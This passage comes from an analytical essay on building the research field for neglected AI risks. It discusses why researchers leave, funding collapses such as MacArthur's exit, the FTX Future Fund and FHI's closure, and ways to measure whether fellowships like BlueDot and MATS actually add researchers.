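| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% | 32.3% |

Clay thought it inefficient that over 10% of fellows went on to another programme. One commenter replied that a fellowship pays for a career change, which might take some people three months and others six. The table gives this reply some support. ERA's fellows mostly took their other fellowship afterwards, while MATS's fellows mostly took theirs before, which looks more like career progress than repeating fellowships without advancing. But the same pattern would appear if MATS's fellows found jobs and ERA's did not. People are also less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn,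 so some earlier fellowships are probably missing from the data.

A small programme can ask each repeat applicant what they would learn from another fellowship. Someone who took a general programme first, for the technical training, has a good answer. If someone is applying for a third fellowship because there are no jobs, a one-year salary would probably serve them better.

### Why people leave

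No one appears to have surveyed people who stopped working on AI safety, let alone on one of the neglected risks. The existing evidence comes mostly from individual cases, many of them in other fields.

Some people leave because there are too few posts. The MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy, gave 13 organisations $5.5 million to bring new people into work on nuclear weapons, and some participants found jobs. But the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that a few of these organisations noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. It also describes newcomers struggling to establish themselves in a field that the same people had led for decades. The evaluation does not count departures, so this evidence is anecdotal, but one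 would expect people to leave when a programme adds recruits without adding posts.

Short contracts can have the same effect in a growing institution. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that studied threats to humanity's survival, hired researchers for two or three years at a time. In the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, FHI researcher Sandberg (2024) estimates that the institute offered about 30% of them an extension. If every contract lasted three years, that would be equivalent to losing a third of the staff each year.

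Sandberg defends the institute's use of short contracts. Oxford made it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual people, and he thinks they selected for people who loved the work. The contracts may also have put off people with children or without savings. Many who left the institute stayed in the field, which researchers can do only if the field has other employers.

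The evidence that company salaries draw people away is weak. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in his dataset, about 30, worked at leading AI companies but not on explicit safety teams. He did not find out why they had gone there. The journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI had to keep to Oxford's pay scale and that many of its former researchers now work at AI companies. Pay may have mattered less to them than computing power, colleagues or the institute's decline. Companies can also draw people away from work on a neglected risk without drawing them out of AI safety, for example by hiring an s-risk researcher for a general safety team.

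Isolation is another plausible reason people leave, but there is little evidence for it. *The Case for More Fun in the Nuke Field* (2026), a Scoville Fellowship opinion piece about nuclear policy, calls on the field's leaders to recognise a lack of connection and proposes monthly social events for early- and mid-career people. It doesn't show that lonely people leave. Still, someone who studies AI-enabled coups in an ordinary political science department may have no colleague who has read the same papers, and spending a few weeks a year at another group's office would cost little.

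Exhaustion may be most common among the people who run organisations. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts at FHI, sometimes worked 22-hour days. When she left in June 2022, the university supplied a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Ough does not say why she left, and one case can't show how common exhaustion is. But a small group that depends on one person working such hours will probably struggle when that person leaves.

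People also leave because they stop believing their work matters, and they are sometimes right. FHI spent its first years largely on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. By 2010 its researchers had concluded that the subject would probably matter much less in the coming years than artificial intelligence or global catastrophes, and most of them moved on. Enhancement ethics lost several capable people, but the move helped create the field of AI safety. Organisers should therefore ask people why they are leaving. If three researchers in a row say that the main question cannot be answered, the research agenda needs more attention than salaries.

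### Posts, journals and places to meet

Because individual researchers come and go, a field needs institutions that outlast them. FHI built several for the study of catastrophic risk. It held an early conference on the subject in 2008 and published a book of essays that became a standard reference. From 2018 it offered two-year posts to young researchers and scholarships to Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. Sandberg thinks one of its key roles was to give people in new fields a stable place to visit and talk.

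The neglected AI risks have much less. This is what each seems to have in 2026:

| Risk | Posts | Doctoral places | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between AI systems | a Carnegie Mellon laboratory and a foundation | 14 fellows chosen for 2026 | summer school; workshops at machine-learning conferences |
| AI welfare | a nonprofit, a university centre and a company programme | no dedicated scheme found | a summit in New York |
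| S-risk | mainly one institute | no dedicated scheme found | a summer fellowship |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | Forethought and a few smaller groups | no dedicated scheme found | none found |
| Gradual disempowerment | none found | none found | none found |

Few of these posts are permanent. A professor such as Vincent Conitzer can expect to keep his, but most of the others depend on the next grant or on a company's continued interest. A doctoral student with four years of funding has a longer guarantee than many institute directors have.

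None of the five risks seems to have a journal of its own. A quarterly journal with eight articles an issue needs 32 articles a year. A hypothetical field of 12 researchers who each finished two papers a year would supply only 24, even if the editors accepted everything. A special issue of an existing journal is more realistic. FHI's researchers published at established AI conferences, partly because many AI practitioners doubted that AI safety had any real science in it. Sandberg believes that publishing there helped make the subject credible.

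A small field can also hold its meetings alongside other people's. FHI ran its December 2012 conference alongside an existing one on artificial general intelligence, so that people in Oxford for one could attend both. Shared offices provide similar contact all year. In 2021 FHI moved into Trajan House with several nonprofits, and the building's planners set up the lunch room so that people from different organisations would meet. Researchers on a neglected risk can rent desks in the AI safety offices in Berkeley or London long before there are enough of them to fill a building.

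### MacArthur's withdrawal from nuclear security

In February 2021 the MacArthur Foundation told its grantees that it would stop funding work on nuclear weapons. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, it had spent $100 million on the subject between 2015 and 2020, and $460 million over three decades. Toma (2022) calculated in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear security, and that MacArthur provided about $15 million of this, or nearly a third. Other estimates of MacArthur's share range from 45% to 54%.

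MacArthur had treated the subject as a "big bet", a large programme meant to achieve major change within a fixed time. The foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* explains that it left because it could not see how its strategy would reach its goals in that time. One goal concerned the material used in nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, which MacArthur had funded, objected that experts had been trying since the 1960s to end production of this material and eliminate the stockpiles, and that five to ten years was too short a test. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports similar frustration among other grantees.

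MacArthur left the field more considerately than most funders do. It gave about three years' notice and set aside $30 million for the transition, including $12.8 million in unrestricted funding for ten organisations that the field depended on. It also trained grantees to raise money and looked for other donors. By 2024, nearly half of the ten had found some replacement funding. Most organisations were anxious but hopeful, while a couple were confident and a couple thought that they or their field were in crisis.

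Organisations that had never relied heavily on MacArthur coped best. John Tierney, director of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy that his organisation was very stable and would adjust.

Toma, who had worked in philanthropy for more than 15 years, predicted with "very high confidence" that the withdrawal would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain. She was trying to persuade donors to give more. No one appears to have counted the posts lost or traced the people who held them. The evaluators finished their interviews in July 2024, too early to see what happened after the final grants ran out. They found that recent recruits left first, which is consistent with Toma's prediction, but their report does not give the number of experts who left.

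At first the loss seemed manageable because a new donor had appeared. Toma expected Longview Philanthropy to give about $10 million a year, which would reduce the gap left by MacArthur to about $5 million.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Longview's money was supposed to come from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. Longview had already hired experienced grantmakers when the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, but it had only about $500,000 to give to nuclear weapons policy in 2023, according to *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*. Open Philanthropy did not replace the money, because it had raised its standards for new grants and decided to focus on AI safety and biosecurity. By Toma's figures, the annual gap would have been close to $15 million instead of $5 million.

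The Future Fund began in February 2022, only nine months before FTX failed. It planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and had committed $132 million to 262 grants and investments by June. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) found that at least 20 researchers at leading universities had received awards of more than $100,000 each. University projects had received over $13 million in total. The fund's staff resigned as FTX failed, and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises.

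Korbinian Kettnaker had just begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. The Future Fund had promised him $158,000 for fees and living costs but had not yet paid. His college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find another source, and he left the next day. His university place and signed grant did not protect him because both depended on one donor.

People who had already received their money might have to return it. Under American law, a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover payments made in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, and FTX had two years to bring claims. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023, but a researcher who might have to repay a year's salary can't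 safely spend it. One student was trying to return more than $150,000.

In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, Open Philanthropy invited grantees affected by the collapse to apply for emergency support. This was possible only because AI safety and related fields had a second large funder. Nobody seems to have counted the jobs and studentships that the collapse ended, and Kettnaker's case may be unusual. Established organisations with savings probably had to drop plans before they had to cut staff.

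### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) still had money when it closed. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and it had about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, stopped it from hiring or raising funds. Much of the 2018 grant remained unspent, partly because of the freeze and partly because the faculty had too few administrators to process appointments.

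Researchers left, and the institute could not replace them. By June 2022 its headcount was back to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

FHI and the faculty disagree about who was to blame. FHI's staff believed the faculty had set out to obstruct their work. They had long complained about its administration, and calculated that getting one small grant into their account took 308 emails after both the donor and the university had approved it. The faculty saw FHI as a group that ignored rules on travel, email and expenses and was by then larger than the faculty itself. Ough's account rests mainly on people from FHI, because Chris Timpson, the faculty's chair from 2018, declined to speak to him and the university gave him only a general statement.

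Some of those people also blamed FHI itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once worked there, wrote that the institute had constantly and seriously harmed itself by being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter that criticised its director, Nick Bostrom, for delegating badly and neglecting relations with the university. Sandberg agrees that the institute put too little effort into those relations. The Global Priorities Institute, whose research looked more like ordinary philosophy, belonged to the same faculty and outlasted FHI.

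In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him while it investigated, then concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university told him that the incident played no part in the closure. The hiring freeze had already been in force for more than two years when the email became public.

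FHI's best-known researchers mostly continued their work elsewhere. Toby Ord moved to another part of Oxford to work on AI governance, Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company trying to build safe AI, and Sandberg joined a new centre for research on the long-term future. FHI's largest team had already left in 2021 to become GovAI. Robert Long, who had led FHI's programme on digital minds, still works on AI consciousness. Less is known about FHI's junior staff, although Sandberg says they have gone on to great things.

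The field survived the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) because by 2024 researchers could join other organisations, several of which former FHI staff had helped to create. Founders of a small field therefore have a selfish reason to help other groups start, even groups that will compete with them for money.

### Protections and their price

Having several funders makes a sudden collapse less likely. If each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, a group with one funder has a 10% chance of losing everything. A group that gets half its money from each of two independent funders has a 1% chance of losing both and an 18% chance of losing exactly one. It will have more bad years, but most will be survivable. The calculation fails if both funders depend on the same fortune, as the link between Longview's nuclear programme and FTX showed. Organisers should ask where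 each donor's money comes from before counting it as a separate source.

Relying on several funders takes time and limits an institute's freedom. Each funder wants its own applications and reports, and many want research on topics they choose. Between 2005 and 2016, FHI got 20% of its money from the insurer Amlin, and in return it studied the mathematical models that insurers use for disasters. Sandberg considers this work useful but not a natural fit. He recalls that in the early years the institute sometimes had to take on less relevant work to pay its bills.

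An endowment, which an institution invests so that it can live on the returns, gives the most freedom but is the slowest way to use money. If an institute can safely spend 4% of its endowment a year, it needs $15 million to employ five researchers who cost $120,000 each. The Cooperative AI Foundation started with that amount, which could instead pay 25 researchers for five years. For anyone who agrees with Longview that hard-to-reverse concentrations of power could begin within five years, the larger group is clearly better. Endowments make more sense for questions that will matter for decades, such as how to tell whether a machine can suffer. Even then, an institution with a guaranteed income may continue long after it has stopped being useful.

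Multi-year grants are a compromise between security for grantees and flexibility for funders. MacArthur's grantees told its evaluators that flexible support over several years had been invaluable, and Tierney said that not having to reapply every year made planning easier. Sandberg concludes from FHI's history that long-term money with few conditions is worth more than a large amount. The funder bears most of the disadvantage, because it can't easily move the money to a better project or away from a bad one. The grantee also risks a sudden loss of funding when the grant ends. A funder can prevent this by deciding on renewal at the end of the second year of a three-year grant, so that staff always have at least a year's notice. Such a promise still depends on the funder's finances, and when the Future Fund collapsed, some grantees didn't receive money they had been promised.

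A permanent university post protects the person who holds it better than any grant does, but it doesn't protect their colleagues. FHI's researchers were bound by Oxford's rules but had only temporary contracts. Those rules made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines, or anyone without a conventional academic career. During the pandemic, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit had a donor willing to fund the expansion of his COVID-19 forecasts to the whole world. The expansion never happened because the university's procedures made it too difficult to accept the money and hire software engineers.

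GovAI left Oxford to escape such restrictions and has grown as an independent organisation. FHI's senior staff considered leaving too, but valued their connection with the university too much. A small field might get some of the benefits of both arrangements by having one or two professors in permanent university posts, who supervise doctoral students, and a separate nonprofit that employs everyone else and can hire an engineer within a month. Work on the subject could then continue if either the nonprofit lost its funding or the university lost interest.

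## Measuring whether a programme added researchers

A funder deciding whether to renew a fellowship's grant will usually ask how many of its alumni now work in the field. The funder also needs to know how good their work is and how many of them would be working in the field without the fellowship. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

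These questions can have very different answers. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams that work on a project with a research mentor for a few weeks. The assessors behind Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* traced 101 people who had taken part in three online rounds, and counted them in several ways:

| What the person had done | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written something about AI or AI safety, including blog posts | 67 | 66% |
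| Published on the subject | 48 | 48% |
| Published on it only after the camp, not counting the camp project | 21 | 21% |
| The same, and plausibly changed direction because of the camp | 8 | 8% |

An organiser could accurately quote either 66% or 8% for the same 101 people. The last row is the closest to a counterfactual effect, but it depends on an assessor's guess about what 21 strangers would otherwise have done. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, which disclosed that two of its directors had attended the camp. Arb did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research because it considered this too difficult.

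### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot has released unusually complete figures for its 2022 course on AI alignment. It received 450 applications and offered 342 places, at a cost of £440 per student. Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. About two years later, they looked up each person's online profiles and writing, and surveyed the alumni. They concluded that 123 of the 342 (36%) were by then working on AI safety roughly full time.

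That leaves 105 newcomers. In their applications, 85 said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 expressed no interest in such a career, because they either intended to do something else or had no plans. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, and that the course helped the 85 find good jobs sooner.

The cost per added researcher is:

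total cost ÷ (alumni in the field − alumni who would have been there anyway)

The total cost was 342 × £440, or £150,480. The result depends almost entirely on how many of the 105 newcomers one credits to the course:

| Newcomers credited to the course | Researchers added | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| All 105 | 105 | £1,400 |
| The 20, and half of the 85 | 62.5 | £2,400 |
| The 20, and a tenth of the 85 | 28.5 | £5,300 |
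| Only the 20 | 20 | £7,500 |
| Half of the 20, and none of the 85 | 10 | £15,000 |

The range from £1,400 to £7,500 is a reasonable summary of BlueDot's evidence, but the last row shows that £7,500 is not an upper limit. People who apply for a course on AI alignment are already curious about it, even if they mention no career plans on the application form, so some of the 20 might have entered the field as it grew even without the course. But wanting a job in AI safety doesn't guarantee getting one, so the course probably made the difference for at least a few of the 85.

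Helping someone start sooner also has some value. If the 85 each began six months earlier than they otherwise would have, the field gained 42.5 years of work. If the 20 each stay for five years, it gains another 100 years. On these invented assumptions, the earlier starts account for 30% of the benefit, and each extra year of work cost about £1,060.

BlueDot didn't record attendance reliably in 2022, so it can't say how many of the 342 did the reading or came to the sessions. Some of the 123 may have dropped out after a week. It is also unclear whether the £440 includes staff pay. Assessing applications took two people two weeks, and running the course took one person three months.

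BlueDot had turned down 108 applicants who could have served as a comparison group, but nobody appears to have looked them up. Suppose that 20% of them (an invented figure) were working in AI safety two years later. If the 342 admitted applicants would have done equally well on their own, about 68 of them would have been in the field without the course, so the course would have added 55 people at about £2,700 each. That estimate of 55 would be too high, since BlueDot presumably rejected the weaker applicants, but it would not depend on how staff interpreted old application forms.

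Arb Research made a similar calculation for AI Safety Camp. It assumed that the camp would have 100 participants a year and that 5–10% of them would become researchers in the field because of it. Using the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000, it estimated a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per added researcher, with a central range of $12,000 to $30,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the budget, which organisers can check afterwards.

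These amounts are all small compared with the cost of employing a researcher. Arb Research put the typical nonprofit grant for an AI safety researcher at about $80,000 a year. A funder who spends $30,000 to add a researcher and then supports them at that rate for five years pays $430,000 in total, of which recruitment is 7%. For this funder, halving the cost of recruitment matters much less than finding people whose work is worth the other $400,000. Reducing recruitment costs matters more if a university or government will pay the salary.

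### BlueDot's later results

80,000 Hours makes a much larger claim. Of the 7,000 people BlueDot's courses have reached, nearly 1,000 have full-time jobs in AI safety. If the courses made each of these people around 10% more likely to join the field, 80,000 Hours argues, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

The 10% is an assumption, and it can mean several things. If the courses had raised the chance of joining the field by ten percentage points for all 7,000 people, they would have added 700 researchers. If they had multiplied everyone's chance by 1.1, about 91 of the 1,000 would have joined because of BlueDot. The figure of 100 is a tenth of the 1,000, which assumes that nine in ten would be in the field anyway.

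This estimate is more cautious than BlueDot's own judgement about 2022, when it credited the course with 20 of the 123 people in the field, or 16%. The same share of 1,000 would be about 160. But the 1,000 may include people who already worked in AI safety when they enrolled, as 18 of the 123 did. If the proportion was similar, only about 850 were newcomers, and a tenth of those is 85. The true number might be 50 or 200, and nobody has measured it with a comparison group. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a full calculation would also have to account for alumni who will later enter or leave the field, and for the contribution of facilitators who are not on BlueDot's staff.

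About 14% of the 7,000 have jobs in AI safety, compared with 36% of the people on the 2022 course. Many of the 7,000 took a course recently and have had less time to find a job. BlueDot may also have become less selective as it grew, or have had less time to search for each person. Applying the 2022 rate to later courses would therefore overestimate their results.

BlueDot's current figures are harder to interpret. BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. According to BlueDot's *About us*, over 10,000 people have taken its courses, which now cover biosecurity as well as AI. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, compared with 1,000 in the earlier claim. The two claims could be consistent if an "impactful role" needn't be a full-time job in AI safety, or if "graduates" excludes people who didn't finish. Without a definition, readers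 can't tell whether BlueDot is getting better results or using a looser standard.

One can't estimate BlueDot's cost per researcher from its finances either. It has raised $71 million, but it has awarded $12.6 million of that as grants and may not have spent the rest.

### MATS and the alumni who don't reply

Programmes often rely on surveys, and alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer them. If a share r of alumni reply, and a share p of those who reply work in the field, then the true share lies between:

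r × p, if everyone who didn't reply has left the field, and

r × p + (1 − r), if everyone who didn't reply is still in it.

Suppose that half of a programme's alumni reply to a survey, and 80% of those who reply work in the field. The true share of alumni working in the field could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the others do, to 90%, if all of them do. The width of this range always equals the share who didn't reply, so better questions won't narrow it unless more alumni reply.

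Arb Research surveyed all past participants in AI Safety Camp and received 24 replies, about 10% of the total. Four respondents, or 17%, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start work on alignment. If it had been pivotal for no one else, the share would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Arb Research therefore relied mainly on the 101 people it had traced through public records, and chose 5–10% as its estimate.

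MATS received 123 replies to a survey of its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. It has since reported supporting 446 fellows, so if it surveyed all of them, about 28% replied. Even if 80% of respondents worked in AI safety, the survey alone couldn't show whether the share among all fellows was 22%, 94% or somewhere in between, because it depends on how many of the others did. An unsigned analysis of the replies also gives inconsistent figures for the share of respondents at AI safety organisations, with about 95% in its table and 50–80% or more in its text. According to the analysis, people with successful careers were more likely to respond, and the results should be read as an upper bound.

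In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS reported that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. In another version of the call, MATS explains that these shares cover only people who finished before 2025. Judging by the sizes of the two most recent rounds at the time, that group was roughly 270 people, so 80% means about 215 people rather than 357 of the 446. Leaving out recent fellows is sensible, because many of them would still have been in the funded extension. MATS doesn't explain in either version how it found out where people worked. Clay's LinkedIn search gave a similar share, but he didn't try to estimate how many fellows would have entered the field anyway.

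When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills probably make someone a better researcher, but a stronger CV or a reference may only help them get a job that another good candidate would have taken.

If a programme places 20 people in a field at £7,500 each, but equally good applicants would otherwise have filled half of their posts, the field has gained only ten researchers, at £15,000 each. This could easily happen because most neglected risks have so few posts. Organisers can find out by asking employers whether they had a second candidate they would have been happy to hire.

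### Comparing trainees with rejected applicants

The best evidence about research training comes from medicine, where the NIH, the funder Myers studied, kept records of people it had turned down. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied every application between 1980 and 2000 for these grants, which support people who have just finished a doctorate. Recipients published about one more paper over the next five years, an increase of 20%.

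Jacob and Lefgren got similar results from two methods. The first, ordinary regression, adjusts for recorded differences between applicants. The second, regression discontinuity, compares applicants just above and just below the funder's cut-off. For example, a funder might score applications out of 100 and support those with 70 or more. Applicants with 69 and 71 are probably equally able, so if those with 71 later publish more, the grant is the likely reason.

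Funders don't always follow their own cut-off. NIH staff have some discretion over whom to support, so a person just below the line may get a grant and a person just above it may not. The calculation then becomes:

effect of the grant = jump in results at the cut-off ÷ jump in the share funded at the cut-off

For example, if the share of applicants funded rose from 20% to 80% at the cut-off and the average number of papers rose by 0.6, the effect of a grant would be 0.6 papers ÷ 0.6, or one paper.

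One extra paper in five years is a small effect, and it concerns how much people published rather than whether they became researchers. The applicants already had doctorates in established fields, and many of those rejected could find other posts. A fellowship on s-risks might make more difference, because its rejected applicants have almost nowhere else to study the subject. Still, the finding is a reason not to credit a grant with everything its recipients go on to do.

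Similar studies in other countries are less encouraging. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared Russian medical researchers who won grants with applicants who didn't, and found no effect on their articles or citations. Combining this result with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect. The article attributes this effect to grants going to promising young scientists who already published frequently and would have published more even without the money.

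A study of doctors during the Vietnam War bears more directly on who becomes a researcher. NIH's Associate Training Program brought young doctors to its campus for two or three years of supervised research. Because the programme counted as military service, many doctors with little interest in research applied to avoid the war. Anthony Fauci, who later led NIH's infectious-disease institute, recalled that he went to NIH because he had no choice.

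Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, followed 3,075 men who had reached the final interviews between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended the programme and 1,146 did not. The comparison became possible only in 2015, when an archivist found index cards on unsuccessful applicants that historians had thought destroyed. The team then traced the careers of all but 13 of the men to 2017.

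An earlier evaluation compared the programme's alumni with a random sample of medical school staff. The alumni were far more likely to become professors and deans, but the comparison couldn't show whether the programme had turned doctors into researchers, because everyone in the sample already had an academic job.

Those who attended had better records to begin with, so Azoulay and colleagues estimated each applicant's chance of getting a place from his medical school, earlier publications and other details. They then weighted people as follows:

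weight of someone who attended = 1 ÷ chance of a place

weight of someone who did not = 1 ÷ (1 − chance of a place)

An unsuccessful applicant who had a 75% chance of a place therefore counts as four people, because few applicants that strong were turned down. One with a 20% chance counts as 1.25. After weighting, the two groups are similar in everything the team recorded.

| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Difference before weighting | Difference after weighting |
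|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job in research | 69% | 46% | 23 points | 15–21 points |
| First job in academic medicine | 76% | 57% | 19 points | 7–16 points |
| Papers after training | | | 93% more | about 60–68% more |

These are large effects for a programme of two or three years. But the programme accounted for only 15 to 21 of every 69 trainees who went into research, so claiming credit for all 69 would have exaggerated its effect at least threefold. Azoulay and colleagues also found that alumni later mentored more trainees who themselves became successful researchers, which would be especially valuable in a field short of mentors.

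Weighting can't correct for something that interviewers noticed but nobody wrote down. The study is also not a natural experiment. The team had hoped to use the draft lottery, which ranked men for military service by date of birth, as a source of random variation, but having their number called did not make applicants more likely to attend, perhaps because most had been able to defer their service while they studied.

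Azoulay and colleagues still doubt that hidden talent explains the results. The effect was at least as large among the 1,829 applicants who had published nothing when they applied, so their potential was hard to judge. They also cite a case in which the legislature forced a Houston medical school to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews. Those students did as well as their classmates.

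Doctors who stayed for three years or more published about twice as much over their careers as those who never attended, and those who stayed for two years published about 50% more. The 12 who left within a year did about as well as those who never attended. This might mean that longer training works better, but mentors probably also encouraged the best trainees to stay.

An organiser shouldn't expect a 12-week fellowship to raise the share entering research by 15–21 points. The doctors spent about nine to thirteen times as long at one of the world's leading medical research centres, and the war had concentrated an exceptional group of people there. They also finished as American medical schools were expanding, whereas someone who completes a fellowship on AI-enabled coups enters a field with very few posts. The study's method is easier to apply to such fellowships than its numbers, because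 any programme that interviews more people than it accepts can follow both groups.

### A design for a small programme

Suppose a fellowship on AI-enabled coups interviews 24 people a year for 12 places. Before applications open, the organisers should write down what will count as success. They might count someone as working on the risk if they are paid to spend at least half their time studying it or helping to run an organisation that studies it. A doctoral student writing a thesis on coups would count, but someone taking another short fellowship would not. A separate category for people working on other AI risks would show whether fellows stayed in AI safety but left this subject.

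The application form should ask applicants what they do now and what they will do if they don't get a place. Their answers are more reliable before the decision than two years after it, when fellows may have forgotten how interested they already were. The form should also ask all applicants for permission to contact them later, even if they are unsuccessful.

The best comparison group is the people who only just missed a place. For its summer 2026 round, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on a waiting list, so it already has a list of people to follow. A small fellowship could use a lottery. If selectors agree on the best eight candidates but can't separate the next eight, they can draw lots among them for the four remaining places. The selectors lose little, since they didn't know whom to prefer, and on average the winners and losers will differ only in whether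 they attended.

Some applicants who lose the lottery will apply again and get in. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants had applied to an earlier round. Organisers should keep each person in the group the first lottery assigned them to, because removing those who later get in would leave a weaker comparison group. If a quarter of the losers eventually attend, and attending raises a person's chance of entering the field by 20 points, the measured difference will be only 15 points. Dividing 15 by 0.75 recovers the 20.

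Applicants who are not admitted may also join a different fellowship. The comparison then measures what this programme adds beyond the alternatives. A funder deciding whether to renew the programme needs that estimate, but it understates how much training helps in general.

The organisers should check both groups one year and three years after the admission decision. The one-year check identifies fellows who never found a job, and the three-year check also identifies those who found one and left. Comparing groups after different lengths of time can be very misleading. In the tracker behind MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 26 of 42 fellows from one round had published something after about two years, compared with 12 of 87 from a later round after about six months.

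Tracing people through public profiles before sending a survey avoids much of the non-response problem. If two people independently spend half an hour on each of the 24 finalists, each check takes 24 hours of work. An organiser should first remove any mention of the fellowship from the profiles, so that the people classifying them don't know who attended.

Judging the quality of the research needs more care. MATS reports over 150 papers with more than 7,400 citations, but these counts don't measure a fellow's own contribution. The fellow's mentor may have written much of a joint paper, or might otherwise have written it with someone else. Mentors' ratings are not much better. MATS asks mentors to rate fellows on four separate qualities, but a single overall impression explains 60–70% of the variation in scores, apparently because mentors who like a fellow give high marks for everything.

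At the three-year check, the organisers could instead ask each person in both groups for their best piece of work and send it, with the name removed, to two researchers unconnected with the programme. These judges could say whether they would have funded the work and whether it changed their view of any question in the field. At two hours per piece, reading 24 pieces would take the two judges 96 hours in total, so the organisers should pay them. In a field of a dozen people, specialists will often recognise the writer, so it makes sense for one judge to come from a neighbouring discipline. Some people will have nothing to send, and the results should include them too.

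### What small cohorts cannot show

Suppose 12 people attended the fellowship and 12 similar people just missed it. Three years later, nine of the attendees and six of the others work on the risk. The difference is 25 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to +62, so the programme may have had a large effect or none. If the same proportions held over five rounds, for a total of 60 people in each group, the interval would shrink to between 8 and 42 points.

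Detecting smaller effects takes much larger groups. The lowest estimate of the NIH programme's effect on first jobs in research is roughly a rise from 45% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, a study would need around 170 people in each group. A fellowship with 12 places a year would take 14 years to reach that number. An effect is easier to detect if hardly anyone enters the field without the programme. If 10 of 20 fellows and only 2 of 20 rejected applicants were working on s-risks, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

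A small programme can't measure its effect on exceptional researchers, who may account for much of a field's progress. Seven of the 1,929 doctors who attended the NIH programme won Nobel Prizes, while none of the others did. At that rate, a fellowship with 12 places a year would produce one Nobel Prize winner in 23 years. Its organisers might well find a future leader of the field, but they couldn't tell whether they had chosen and trained that person well or had been lucky.

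Results also arrive after the programme that produced them has changed. Since 2022, BlueDot has rewritten its curriculum, started tracking attendance and replaced discussion leaders found at the last minute with trained ones who each lead several courses, so its 2022 figures are for a different course from the one it runs now. A fellowship that waited five years to collect enough applicants and another three to follow them up would have the same problem.

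Several fellowships could shorten the wait by agreeing on one definition and one follow-up date, then pooling their results. If six programmes each followed ten fellows and ten people who had narrowly missed a place each year, they would reach 170 in each group in about three years. The pooled result would be an average, so it wouldn't show which programme was best. But funders could learn from it whether short fellowships on neglected risks add researchers at all, which nobody has yet measured.

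## Deciding how fast to grow

In a field of 20 people, one of the researchers usually has to run any fellowship. Even if the fellowship adds researchers, the group must decide how much of its own research to give up to run it.

### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that a researcher who brings in an equally able friend gains a second career's worth of research using only a little of her own time.

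Bergal calls this the naive case. It assumes that the researcher's own work would not have been too good to give up, and that she can persuade people as able as herself. Someone on the verge of an important result, for example, should probably finish it. Bergal's surveys and interviews mostly support the second premise. Bergal relies on intuition for the first, and says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work.

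She nevertheless thinks that many recent hires at the larger safety organisations could start or help start field-building organisations, and would do more good that way. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her he didn't know how many were capable of it, but that those who were should strongly consider it.

The argument also needs the recruit to find a post, stay in it, and not have come anyway. One can put these conditions into a rough formula:

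years of work gained = chance that the recruit would not have come anyway × years they work × their productivity relative to the recruiter's

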